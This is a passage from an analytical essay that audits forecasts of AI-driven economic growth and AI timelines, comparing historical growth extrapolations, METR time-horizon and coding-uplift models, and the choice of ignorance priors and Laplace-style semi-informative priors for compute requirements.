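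In his May 2026 slides, Jones plots US income per person since about 1880 beside a line that rises by 2% a year. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period, and income stayed close to the line. In the scenario he calls "business as usual", AI is the latest of these inventions and keeps growth at 2% for a while longer. The number borrowed from history is the change in the growth rate after past inventions, which was about zero.

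That zero is hard to interpret. Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If so, each had a large effect that isn't visible in the chart. He doesn't forecast 2% himself. He calls faster growth "distinctly possible" in his paper's abstract, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

The same 150 years can also support a forecast of slower growth. Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, points out that part of the 2% came from rising education and a rising share of resources going to research, and neither can rise forever. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If they are right, productivity growth of 2% falls to 1% once productivity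 has doubled.

The long and short records also measure different things. The 2% is growth in income per person, but Hanson and Roodman modelled total output, which for most of history grew mainly because population did. When Roodman fitted his equation to world output per person, output per person became infinite by 6600 BCE in the typical simulation.

### Estimates for the next ten years

Forecasts for the near term are much smaller. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) report that recent studies expect AI to add between 0.1 and about 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth. Several of these studies use a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) explains:

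productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical blog post, explains how Acemoglu arrived at 4.6% as the share of tasks AI will affect. He combined one study's estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another's that automating 23% of such tasks would be profitable. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his result at about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 0.5% over a decade, which implies an average saving of about 11% on that 4.6% of tasks.

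None of these inputs comes from past economic growth. The 23% comes from a study that covered only computer vision, a narrower technology, and applying it to language models assumes that they are just as expensive to put to work. If automating all the exposed tasks were profitable, the same formula would give about 0.22 points a year. The blog post's main objection is that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Faster research is an obvious candidate, since the formula counts only savings on existing tasks.

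Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made two estimates of how much AI would add to annual productivity growth. For the first, they treated AI as a repeat of the electricity and information technology revolutions, so the result, 0.8 to 1.3 points, is borrowed entirely from the past. For the second, they used Acemoglu's formula with a different reading of the studies on AI and got about 0.7 points, the figure that Jones and Tonetti quote. The gap between 0.05 and 0.7 comes from a disagreement about the evidence on AI, so better measurements could narrow it. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper that also adds up savings on particular tasks, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points.

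Forecasters can also use past investment in software as the precedent. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the economist Jonathan Haskel uses it to estimate a gain of up to 1 point a year in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe. The technology is the same in both places, so the difference between the estimates comes from the two regions' economic records.

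The choice of precedent also determines how long a forecaster expects a gain in growth to last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised growth only while it was spreading, with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which improved research. A forecaster who compares AI to the light bulb expects growth to return to normal once most companies use AI.

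### Weak data and few episodes

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found most of the evidence for the long acceleration extremely unreliable. Many researchers rely on a population series from the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman took his population figures for those years from the same reference work as Kremer. For income, he assumed $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. Other population series look similar mainly because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures.

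Garfinkel concluded that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. If so, history contains only one well-documented case of growth speeding up. Looking at regions separately doesn't add cases, because Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and the records for the Americas before European contact are too short.

Roodman tested his result by raising all the uncertain early figures together, and then lowering them, by a factor of up to 2.7. The projected date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But an error in just one figure could matter more. Growth seems to have been faster after 1 CE than before it, and a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for that year could create this difference.

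Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that point in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* but still favours continuous acceleration, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and because a single curve needs fewer parameters than a series of separate modes. In another comment, Roodman argues that a history of sudden jumps is no reason to expect steady growth. If Hanson's jumps continued, each arriving sooner and bringing faster growth than the last, they would also end in a singularity. Roodman also gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the acceleration a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to the data, which seems fair.

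On the 0-to-4 scale used earlier, US income data deserve a 4, and world output before 1500 deserves a 1. Both records get a 1 for similarity, because neither includes a period when machines could do most of the thinking that people do.

### The argument from the mechanism

In a report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. His main argument relies on a cause of past growth rather than the shape of the growth curve. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Davidson argues that AI could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

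One theory explains both the accelerating growth of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth of the past 150. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers, as Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Growth accelerates only if more output leads to more researchers. Which period is the better guide to growth with AI then depends on whether AI can take the place of additional people.

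Roodman's paper contains a model that shows how strong the loop has to be. Suppose output doubles, and let a be the share of production that comes from inputs which grow with output:

1. Those inputs eventually double, which multiplies output by 2^a.
2. Research spending doubles too, which multiplies productivity by 2^r, where r is the returns to research.
3. Together they multiply output by 2^(a + r), so growth accelerates if a + r is above 1.

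In Roodman's illustrative economy, machines, skills and population each have a share of 0.3, and natural resources have the remaining 0.1. He uses US data for 1930 to 2015 to derive a value corresponding to an r of 0.25.

| Inputs that grow with output | a | a + r | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, skills and population (before about 1880) | 0.9 | 1.15 | Yes |
| Machines and skills (since then) | 0.6 | 0.85 | No |
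| Machines, skills and AI workers in place of people | 0.9 | 1.15 | Yes |

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on "knife-edge conditions". In a model where growth comes only from accumulating inputs, a share slightly below 1 leads to diminishing returns, and a share slightly above 1 leads to infinity. But research lowers the threshold to 0.75 when r is 0.25, and any share above that produces acceleration, so the conclusion doesn't require an exact value. Still, 0.9 is not far above the threshold. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti describe would weaken the loop until AI could do nearly every task.

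### What is left without the historical series

Keeping the mechanism and dropping the record of past growth affects the forecasts very differently:

| Forecast | Number taken from past growth | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Each mode grows about 150 to 250 times as fast as the last | A faster mode is possible; his separate model of AI workers suggests a doubling time of about a year or less |
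| Roodman | B = 0.55 | Growth accelerates if AI replaces people, but at no particular date |
| Jones's "business as usual" | Great inventions leave growth at 2% | Growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, including AI researchers |
| Acemoglu | None | The same estimate, still without faster research |
| Aghion and Bunel, past revolutions | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | Nothing, though their estimate of 0.7 from the formula survives |

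Roodman's date changes the most. If every input grows with output, his model implies that B equals r/(1 + r). A B of 0.55 therefore corresponds to an r of about 1.2, almost five times the 0.25 from modern US data. An r of 0.25 gives a B of only 0.2. Starting from growth of 3.7% a year, this lengthens the wait until output becomes infinite from about 49 years to 135. If AI first raised growth to 10% a year, the wait with the same B would be 50 years. The mechanism supports acceleration, but the date depends on r and on how much AI raises growth at the start.

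The mechanism also relies on an analogy. The value of r comes from research by people, and the loop assumes that additional AI systems will contribute to research as additional people once did. Data on the whole economy can't yet test this assumption. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* finds it too early to be certain whether AI is affecting economy-wide productivity.

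## Replacing a borrowed number with a measurement on AI systems

If researchers have already measured an input to a forecasting model on AI systems, an auditor should try that measurement first. The compute requirement is a good test of this advice because it is the most influential input in the Full Takeoff Model and depends heavily on comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead bases its requirement on how AI performs on software tasks, which removes the brain from the calculation but leaves several judgements about people.

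### From time horizons to a compute requirement

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then tests AI on the same tasks. An AI's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a chosen success rate. One task in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours. The paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about an hour.

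The AI Futures Model turns this trend into a compute requirement in three steps:

1. Estimate how much extra effective compute each doubling of the horizon has taken.
2. Judge what horizon an AI would need to replace all the programmers at an AI company.
3. Extend the trend to that horizon and read off the effective compute.

The result is the requirement for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

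The model's first stage ends when that AI arrives. Until then, AI does a growing share of the coding, which speeds up research and brings the next AI sooner. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researcher at choosing experiments. Extra coding helps less by this point because the company has limited compute for experiments. The third stage goes from fully automated research to superintelligence, measured in the units of human ability described earlier. With the December inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, better choice of experiments alone was enough to keep progress accelerating in 38% of simulations.

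### The published dates and the August 2026 update

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was about the end of 2029, and Lifland's was in 2032. Both had set their dates at least a year later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

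The AI Futures Project's August update, still the latest on its blog in late November, made the dates slightly earlier and changed the method. The project names two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about whether doublings get easier. The modellers therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). They give uplift the most weight.

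A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the amount above 1x doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | May 2028 |
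| Uplift is now 1.04x | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4x | September 2027 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder corresponds to 32x | September 2028 |

The full model also lets AI speed up its own development. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the model's uplift-based median as October 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival before November 2026 and a 10% chance after May 2031.

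Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the model needs, but the data are poor. The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. An earlier survey gave 1.25x, but that was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change of method. The 1.04x is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks underestimates uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Epoch AI studied work on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but had no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI, so it had to rely on language models' estimates.

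Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because all three methods give similar dates. However, the same people chose the inputs for all of them, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own inputs. The methods also share one set of projections for compute and research staff, so an error in them would shift all three dates. Revenue is the least direct measure of the three, since a company can earn more by winning customers for the AI it already has.

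### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa left them out mainly because of one parameter in the larger model, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

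The effect is so large because the reductions compound over many doublings. Lifland's median requirement is a horizon of about 130 years of work, which is 18 doublings from one hour. If every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, the total is 18 times as many OOMs as the first doubling takes. If each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs than the last, the total is only 8.5 times as many, and even an infinite horizon would take only 10 times as many.

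Kwa's model works as follows:

1. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does a share f of the tasks, human labour on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1−f).
2. Research output is this labour raised to one power, multiplied by compute raised to another.
3. Software efficiency grows according to the research equation described earlier.
4. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by compute. As it grows by orders of magnitude, f rises along an S-shaped curve.

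Three of the assumptions are deliberately conservative: capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs do, automation never quite reaches 100%, and no task can substitute for another.

The model's median date for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032, though the same document also gives mid-2032. A rough calculation gives a similar date, autumn 2031. In the model, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold at the start of 2026, so effective compute was growing by 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI goes from doing 37.5% of research tasks to 99% over 6.3 OOMs, which takes 5.7 years at that rate. The full model's date is later partly because compute growth slows after 2029.

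Most of the inputs are what Kwa calls "basically educated guesses", based on other models and on asking around, rather than measurements. The two that matter most are how quickly progress gets harder and how steep the S-curve is. The range for steepness is that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%, which means that going from 20% to 99% takes between 3.9 and 10.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Davidson's estimate of the effective FLOP gap was about as wide, at 1 to 8 OOMs, but it covered all cognitive work, not just AI research.

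Removing time horizons therefore makes the uncertainty easier to see but not much smaller. Kwa proposes reducing it by repeating uplift studies over time and giving older AI models the work that people now give to newer ones. Testing the forecasting model against the past is impractical because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### titotal's critique of the earlier model

The AI Futures Project had already used time horizons in a forecast published with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. That June, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecast's equations and code.

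The main criticism was of a curve in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. The forecast gave this curve about 40% of the probability and included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

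Titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both have three adjustable parameters and match the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other only a few months. When run backwards, the forecast also implied that AI research had been much slower in 2022, although one of the forecasters thought AI tools had sped it up by only 3% to 30% since then.

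The forecasters' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) accepts that last point. A bug had caused the problem, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. All the corrections, including those prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The response also agrees that many curves fit the data.

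But the forecasters still defend faster-than-exponential growth, and think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so growth must become faster than exponential if AI is ever to reach that level. They add that a 1,000-year project takes nearly the same skills as a 2,000-year one. Titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way, since an amateur with tutorials might manage a week's work but not a year's, and AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

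The argument about infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. The bend could come long after AI has replaced programmers, in which case an exponential would better predict when that replacement happens. Titotal's objection therefore still applies to the parameter that can move the later model's forecast from 2028 to 2049.

Titotal concluded that people shouldn't base major decisions on such models. The forecasters reply that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Their argument is reasonable as long as readers can see which parts are intuition.

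### What is still borrowed

Three steps between METR's data and the compute requirement still rely on a likeness. The grades use the 0-to-4 scale from earlier.

| Source | Target | Source data | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time that skilled people take | Difficulty for AI | 3 | 2 |
| METR's software and research tasks | All coding at an AI company | 3 | 1 |
| Projects that take people months or decades | AI that can replace all the programmers | 0 | 1 |

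AI fails more often on tasks that take people longer, which gives some support to using human working time as a measure of how hard a task is for AI. But the unit isn't constant, because METR tended to use more skilled people to time the longer tasks. The *AI 2027* forecasters define a task's length as the time people need for it, whereas some of their critics think of it as the number of steps. An AI can have an infinite horizon only under the first definition, so the disagreement about whether doublings of the horizon get easier is partly about what "length" means.

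**Benchmark tasks.** METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even its enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest AI models can't do. The measured horizon also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted time horizons by the end of 2026 of years to decades at 50% reliability and hours or days at 90%. A company that dismissed its programmers would also need AI to do the work that is hard to check.

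Choosing the horizon for full automation is the weakest step. For the *AI 2027* model, one forecaster chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years, which he later raised to about 130 years. Going from 1.5 months to 130 years takes ten doublings, or almost six years at seven months per doubling. Kokotajlo argues that AI needs only a horizon long enough for it to improve faster than its tasks get longer. Lifland writes on the AI Futures Project blog that he doesn't fully understand this reasoning. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the two men's forecasts have not converged, although both use the same data.

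Coding uplift avoids the first of these analogies but relies on another, between helping programmers and replacing them. If AI makes programmers 20 times faster by doing some of their tasks instantly, people still do 5% of the original work. One commenter objected that even a huge speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without programmers. The forecasters expect a continuous transition from helping to replacing, which is plausible, but the remaining 5% may include deciding what to build.

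### When a measurement is better

An auditor can compare a measurement with the borrowed number it replaces by listing every step from the measurement to the model's input and varying the steps that rest on judgement. If varying those steps changes the forecast less than varying the borrowed number did, the measurement is better.

Time horizons fail this test because the parameter for whether horizon doublings get easier moves the arrival date by 21 years. Carlsmith's range for brain speed moves it by less, almost 13 years at the growth rate in Cotra's forecast or 7 years at the faster rate since 2020.

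Another advantage of time horizons is that forecasters can check the trend against new AI models every few months. If doublings are getting easier, the data should eventually show it, but a better count of synapses would not show whether AI needs as much computation as a brain. A measurement can therefore be worth using even if it leaves a wider range, provided new data can correct it well before the forecast date.

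The rule is to use a measurement only for what its data support, and to treat any judgement that extends it further as a separate input. METR's data are a good basis for predicting next year's scores on similar tasks. A forecast of when a company could dismiss its programmers also depends on the 130-year figure, which needs its own row in the audit.

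## How to represent ignorance about compute requirements

An auditor who rejects the comparisons with brains and evolution, and also doubts the step from time horizons to full automation, has nothing reliable to enter for the compute requirement. The Full Takeoff Model still needs a number or a distribution. The auditor could use an ignorance prior, a distribution meant to favour no value over any other, but several distributions fit that description and they give very different forecasts.

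### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to outcomes when there is no reason to prefer one to another. It works for dice, but John Norton's *Problems for Probability* points out that the probabilities there are unambiguous because dice are perfect cubes and people roll them hard. A compute requirement has no such symmetry, so the probabilities the principle gives depend on how someone describes the possibilities.

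The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave an example in the 19th century. Someone draws a random straight line across a circle, from edge to edge. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle? If both ends are random points on the edge, the answer is 1/3. If the line's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything up to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4.

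The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2 if all edge lengths are equally likely. But such a cube has faces of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², and a volume of at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so the chance is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

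### A requirement between 1e27 and 1e41 FLOP

Suppose the auditor knows only that full automation takes between 1e27 and 1e41 FLOP. The lower figure is based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32, and the upper one on the computation performed over the course of evolution. How likely is the requirement to be below 1e30?

| What the auditor treats as equally likely | Chance that the requirement is below 1e30 | Median |
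|---|---|---|
| Every order of magnitude (log-uniform) | 21% | 1e34 |
| Every order of magnitude of two separate factors, which multiply to give the requirement | 9% | 1e34 |
| Every number of FLOP | 1 in 100 billion | 5e40 |
| Every model size, if compute grows as the square of size | 3 in a million | 2.5e40 |
| Every number of such AIs that 1e41 FLOP could train | 99.9% | 2e27 |

The log-uniform figure is 3/14, because 3 of the range's 14 OOMs lie below 1e30. With two factors that each cover 7 OOMs, the requirement is below 1e30 only if the factors together add less than 3 OOMs to the minimum, which has a probability of (3²/2)/7², or 9%. The two-factor case is realistic, because Cotra's formula multiplies a running speed by a length of training. With more factors, the extremes become even less likely, since the factors must all be low or all be high.

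A uniform distribution over FLOP puts 90% of the probability between 1e40 and 1e41, so it is less neutral than it may sound. The result in the row for model size is almost the same. The last row is for training runs per unit of compute instead of compute per training run. If 1e41 FLOP could train between one and 1e14 such AIs, with every number equally likely, then the number is almost certainly above 1e11, so each AI takes less than 1e30 FLOP.

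### The case for a log-uniform prior

The statistician Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that someone who knows nothing about a quantity should give the same distribution whatever unit they use. One forecaster might count FLOP and another might count petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64e19 FLOP. If p(C) is the probability density for a requirement C, and q is the number of small units in a large one, their condition is

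q × p(q × C) = p(C) for every q

Only a density proportional to 1/C, where C is the compute requirement, is scale-invariant. It gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the interval from 1e30 to 1e31 is as likely as the one from 1e40 to 1e41.

Another advantage of a log-uniform prior on compute, C, is that the square root and reciprocal of C are also log-uniform. An auditor who starts from model size, or from the number of AIs that a fixed budget could train, therefore gets the same 21% as one who starts from FLOP. This removes three of the disagreements in the table.

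But a density of 1/C needs endpoints, because without them the total probability is infinite. Norton (2008) adds in *Ignorance and Indifference* that two people who use different units are not in the same state of knowledge, since they know how their units relate. Known endpoints further weaken the case for 1/C, because a uniform distribution between 1e27 and 1e41 FLOP is still uniform in petaflop/s-days, so a change of units no longer rules it out.

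Norton accepts a stricter kind of symmetry, which he illustrates with a glass of wine and water. The ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, and so is the ratio of wine to water. Treating all values of the first ratio as equally likely gives a 1/3 chance that the glass holds more wine than water, while doing the same with the second gives 2/3. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem unchanged, so both ratios should have the same distribution. This holds if the distribution is log-uniform, but not if it is uniform.

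Many other distributions pass too, because the test requires only symmetry on a logarithmic scale. The product of two unknown factors in the table is also symmetrical, around 1e34. So an auditor who accepted this symmetry for compute still could not use it to choose between 21% and 9%. That choice depends on whether the requirement is one unknown quantity or the product of several, which is a claim about how AI works.

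The endpoints of a log-uniform prior also matter. The evolution figure is only the upper bound, but it affects the probability of every value below it. Raising it from 1e41 to 1e45, the figure in Alexander's review, lowers the chance of a requirement below 1e30 from 21% to 17%. Raising it to 1e51, near the top of the range implied by Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, lowers that chance to 12.5%. The audit therefore needs a row for each endpoint that comes from biology.

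### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from these paradoxes. He thinks the principle of indifference is correct and the mistake is to assume that complete ignorance must be represented by a probability distribution.

Norton's argument starts with an example from John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. The principle of indifference gives each a probability of 1/3. But someone who groups Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles has two possibilities, so France gets 1/2. Norton's solution is to give the same degree of belief, "ignorance", to every claim that could be either true or false, including any combination of such claims. Someone completely ignorant of the compute requirement would then be equally ignorant about whether it is below 1e30, between 1e30 and 1e35, or anywhere below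 1e35. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of the combined range has to equal the sum of the probabilities of its two parts.

A person who knows nothing about a claim has no more reason to believe it than to deny it. If belief had to be a probability, they would have to assign 1/2 to every such claim. The claims that the compute requirement is below 1e28 and that it is below 1e40 would then both have a probability of 1/2, so the 12 orders of magnitude between them would have zero probability.

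Symmetry does not solve the problem either, because greater ignorance creates more symmetries than any distribution can satisfy. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known, such as the position of the requirement on a logarithmic scale from 1e27 to 1e41. Then 1 − x and 1 − √(2x − x²) are also numbers between 0 and 1 about which nothing else is known. Giving x and 1 − x the same distribution puts the median at 0.5, or 1e34 FLOP, while giving x and 1 − √(2x − x²) the same distribution puts it at 0.29, or about 1e31 FLOP. Norton proves that no distribution satisfies both conditions. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that problems like the wine and water problem might have too many symmetries for any solution, but in his final book he omitted that admission and called complete ignorance too vague to analyse.

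Norton's argument about complete ignorance is convincing but of little use to a forecaster. As he acknowledges, his ignorance state is not additive and can't be updated on evidence, so a Monte Carlo simulation can't draw values from it and a failed training run doesn't change it. A forecaster also knows something about the requirement, such as which amounts of compute have not been enough. An audit can still use Norton's point that every probability distribution contains information, so a modeller who calls a prior ignorant should say where its shape and endpoints come from.

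### Reporting a set of distributions

A forecaster can report the results of several priors instead of choosing one. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability. It distinguishes a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown. A single prior might give both coins a probability of 1/2 for heads, but several priors would give a range only for the second coin.

The difficulty is deciding which distributions to include in the set. If it contains every distribution between 1e27 and 1e41 FLOP, the chance of a requirement below 1e30 can be anything from 0% to 100%. Learning that 1e28 FLOP was not enough does not narrow this range. Norton separately objects that sets of probabilities imitate ignorance only indirectly and do not treat a claim and its denial alike. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* takes the opposite position, arguing for indifference and against very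 wide ranges of probability.

A smaller set is more useful. An auditor could include distributions that treat the requirement as one unknown quantity or as a product of two, each with an upper endpoint of 1e41 or 1e45. Across this set, the chance of a requirement below 1e30 ranges from 6% to 21%. A funder who would start a project whenever that chance exceeded 5% doesn't need to choose among the distributions, because the chance is above 5% in all of them. If the threshold were 15%, the funder should know that the decision depends on a choice of distribution that the evidence doesn't settle.

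### Why Laplace's rule fails

All these priors spread probability over amounts of compute, but another approach spreads it over attempts. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much research and compute went into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

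The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success and treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020, there were 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of success by 2036 was about 20%.

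The rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten, although very ambitious projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Those figures also depend on how long an attempt is assumed to last, just as the answer in the cube factory example depends on whether one considers edges or volumes. Counting two-year attempts lowers the ten-year figure to 83%, and counting one-month attempts raises it to 99%.

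### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user set four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's value is 1/2, and Davidson's central value is 1/300 for a year of research.
- The start time is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly the user holds the initial estimate. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1.

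If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures with v virtual successes,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(N + n/v)

For example, if an initial estimate of 1/100 is followed by 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with 0.1. Davidson finds the drop to 1/110 unreasonably small and the drop to 1/1100 unreasonably large.

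With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). Setting N to 300, n to 64 and m to 16 gives 16/379, or 4.2% by 2036. The first-trial probability, 1/N, affects the result more than the other three inputs. Changing it to 1/50 gives 12%, and changing it to 1/3000 gives 0.5%.

### Years, researchers or compute

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. This definition follows from the research equation described earlier and the assumption that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, as US research did from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11%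 a year, so a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. Using this definition raises the central result from 4% to 8%.

The third definition is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Davidson counted one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of compute, because over seven years the compute needed for an image classifier had halved about 5.5 times while total researcher-years roughly doubled. On that basis, the chance by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

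Davidson averaged these figures with three estimates that use biology, one of which is log-uniform. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* sets the lower endpoint of this distribution at 1e21 FLOP, enough to run a brain for two weeks while developers fix its bugs, and the upper endpoint at 1e41. It reserves 20% of the probability for requirements above 1e41, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in between. GPT-3 had already ruled out about 2.5 of these OOMs, leaving 90% of the probability. The cheaper training run adds 3.3 OOMs by 2036, which gives a probability of 3.3 × 4% / 90%, or about 15%. The expensive one gives 29%.

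These are the results by 2036 for each definition:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The year 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, so the last column contains another biological analogy.

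With the central first-trial probability, the same formula gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2100 if trials are calendar years. The chance is 30% if trials are researcher-years and research keeps growing by 11% a year, and 28% if trials are defined by compute and the largest training run reaches 1e41 FLOP by then. Davidson's combination of the three definitions gives 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). The central combination is lower partly because it includes a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible.

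Davidson's method prevents the estimate from depending on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. He chooses the first-trial probability to give a sensible chance of success over several decades, so shorter trials get smaller probabilities. But the choice between measuring trials in years, researchers or compute still changes the central estimate almost fourfold, and a forecaster without further information has no reason to prefer one of them.

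### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson calls the priors "semi-informative" because they include some information about other technologies. He took the first-trial probability from four reference classes, or groups of similar cases:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Between 1/3000 and 1/50; conservative estimate 1/300 | Most |
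| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

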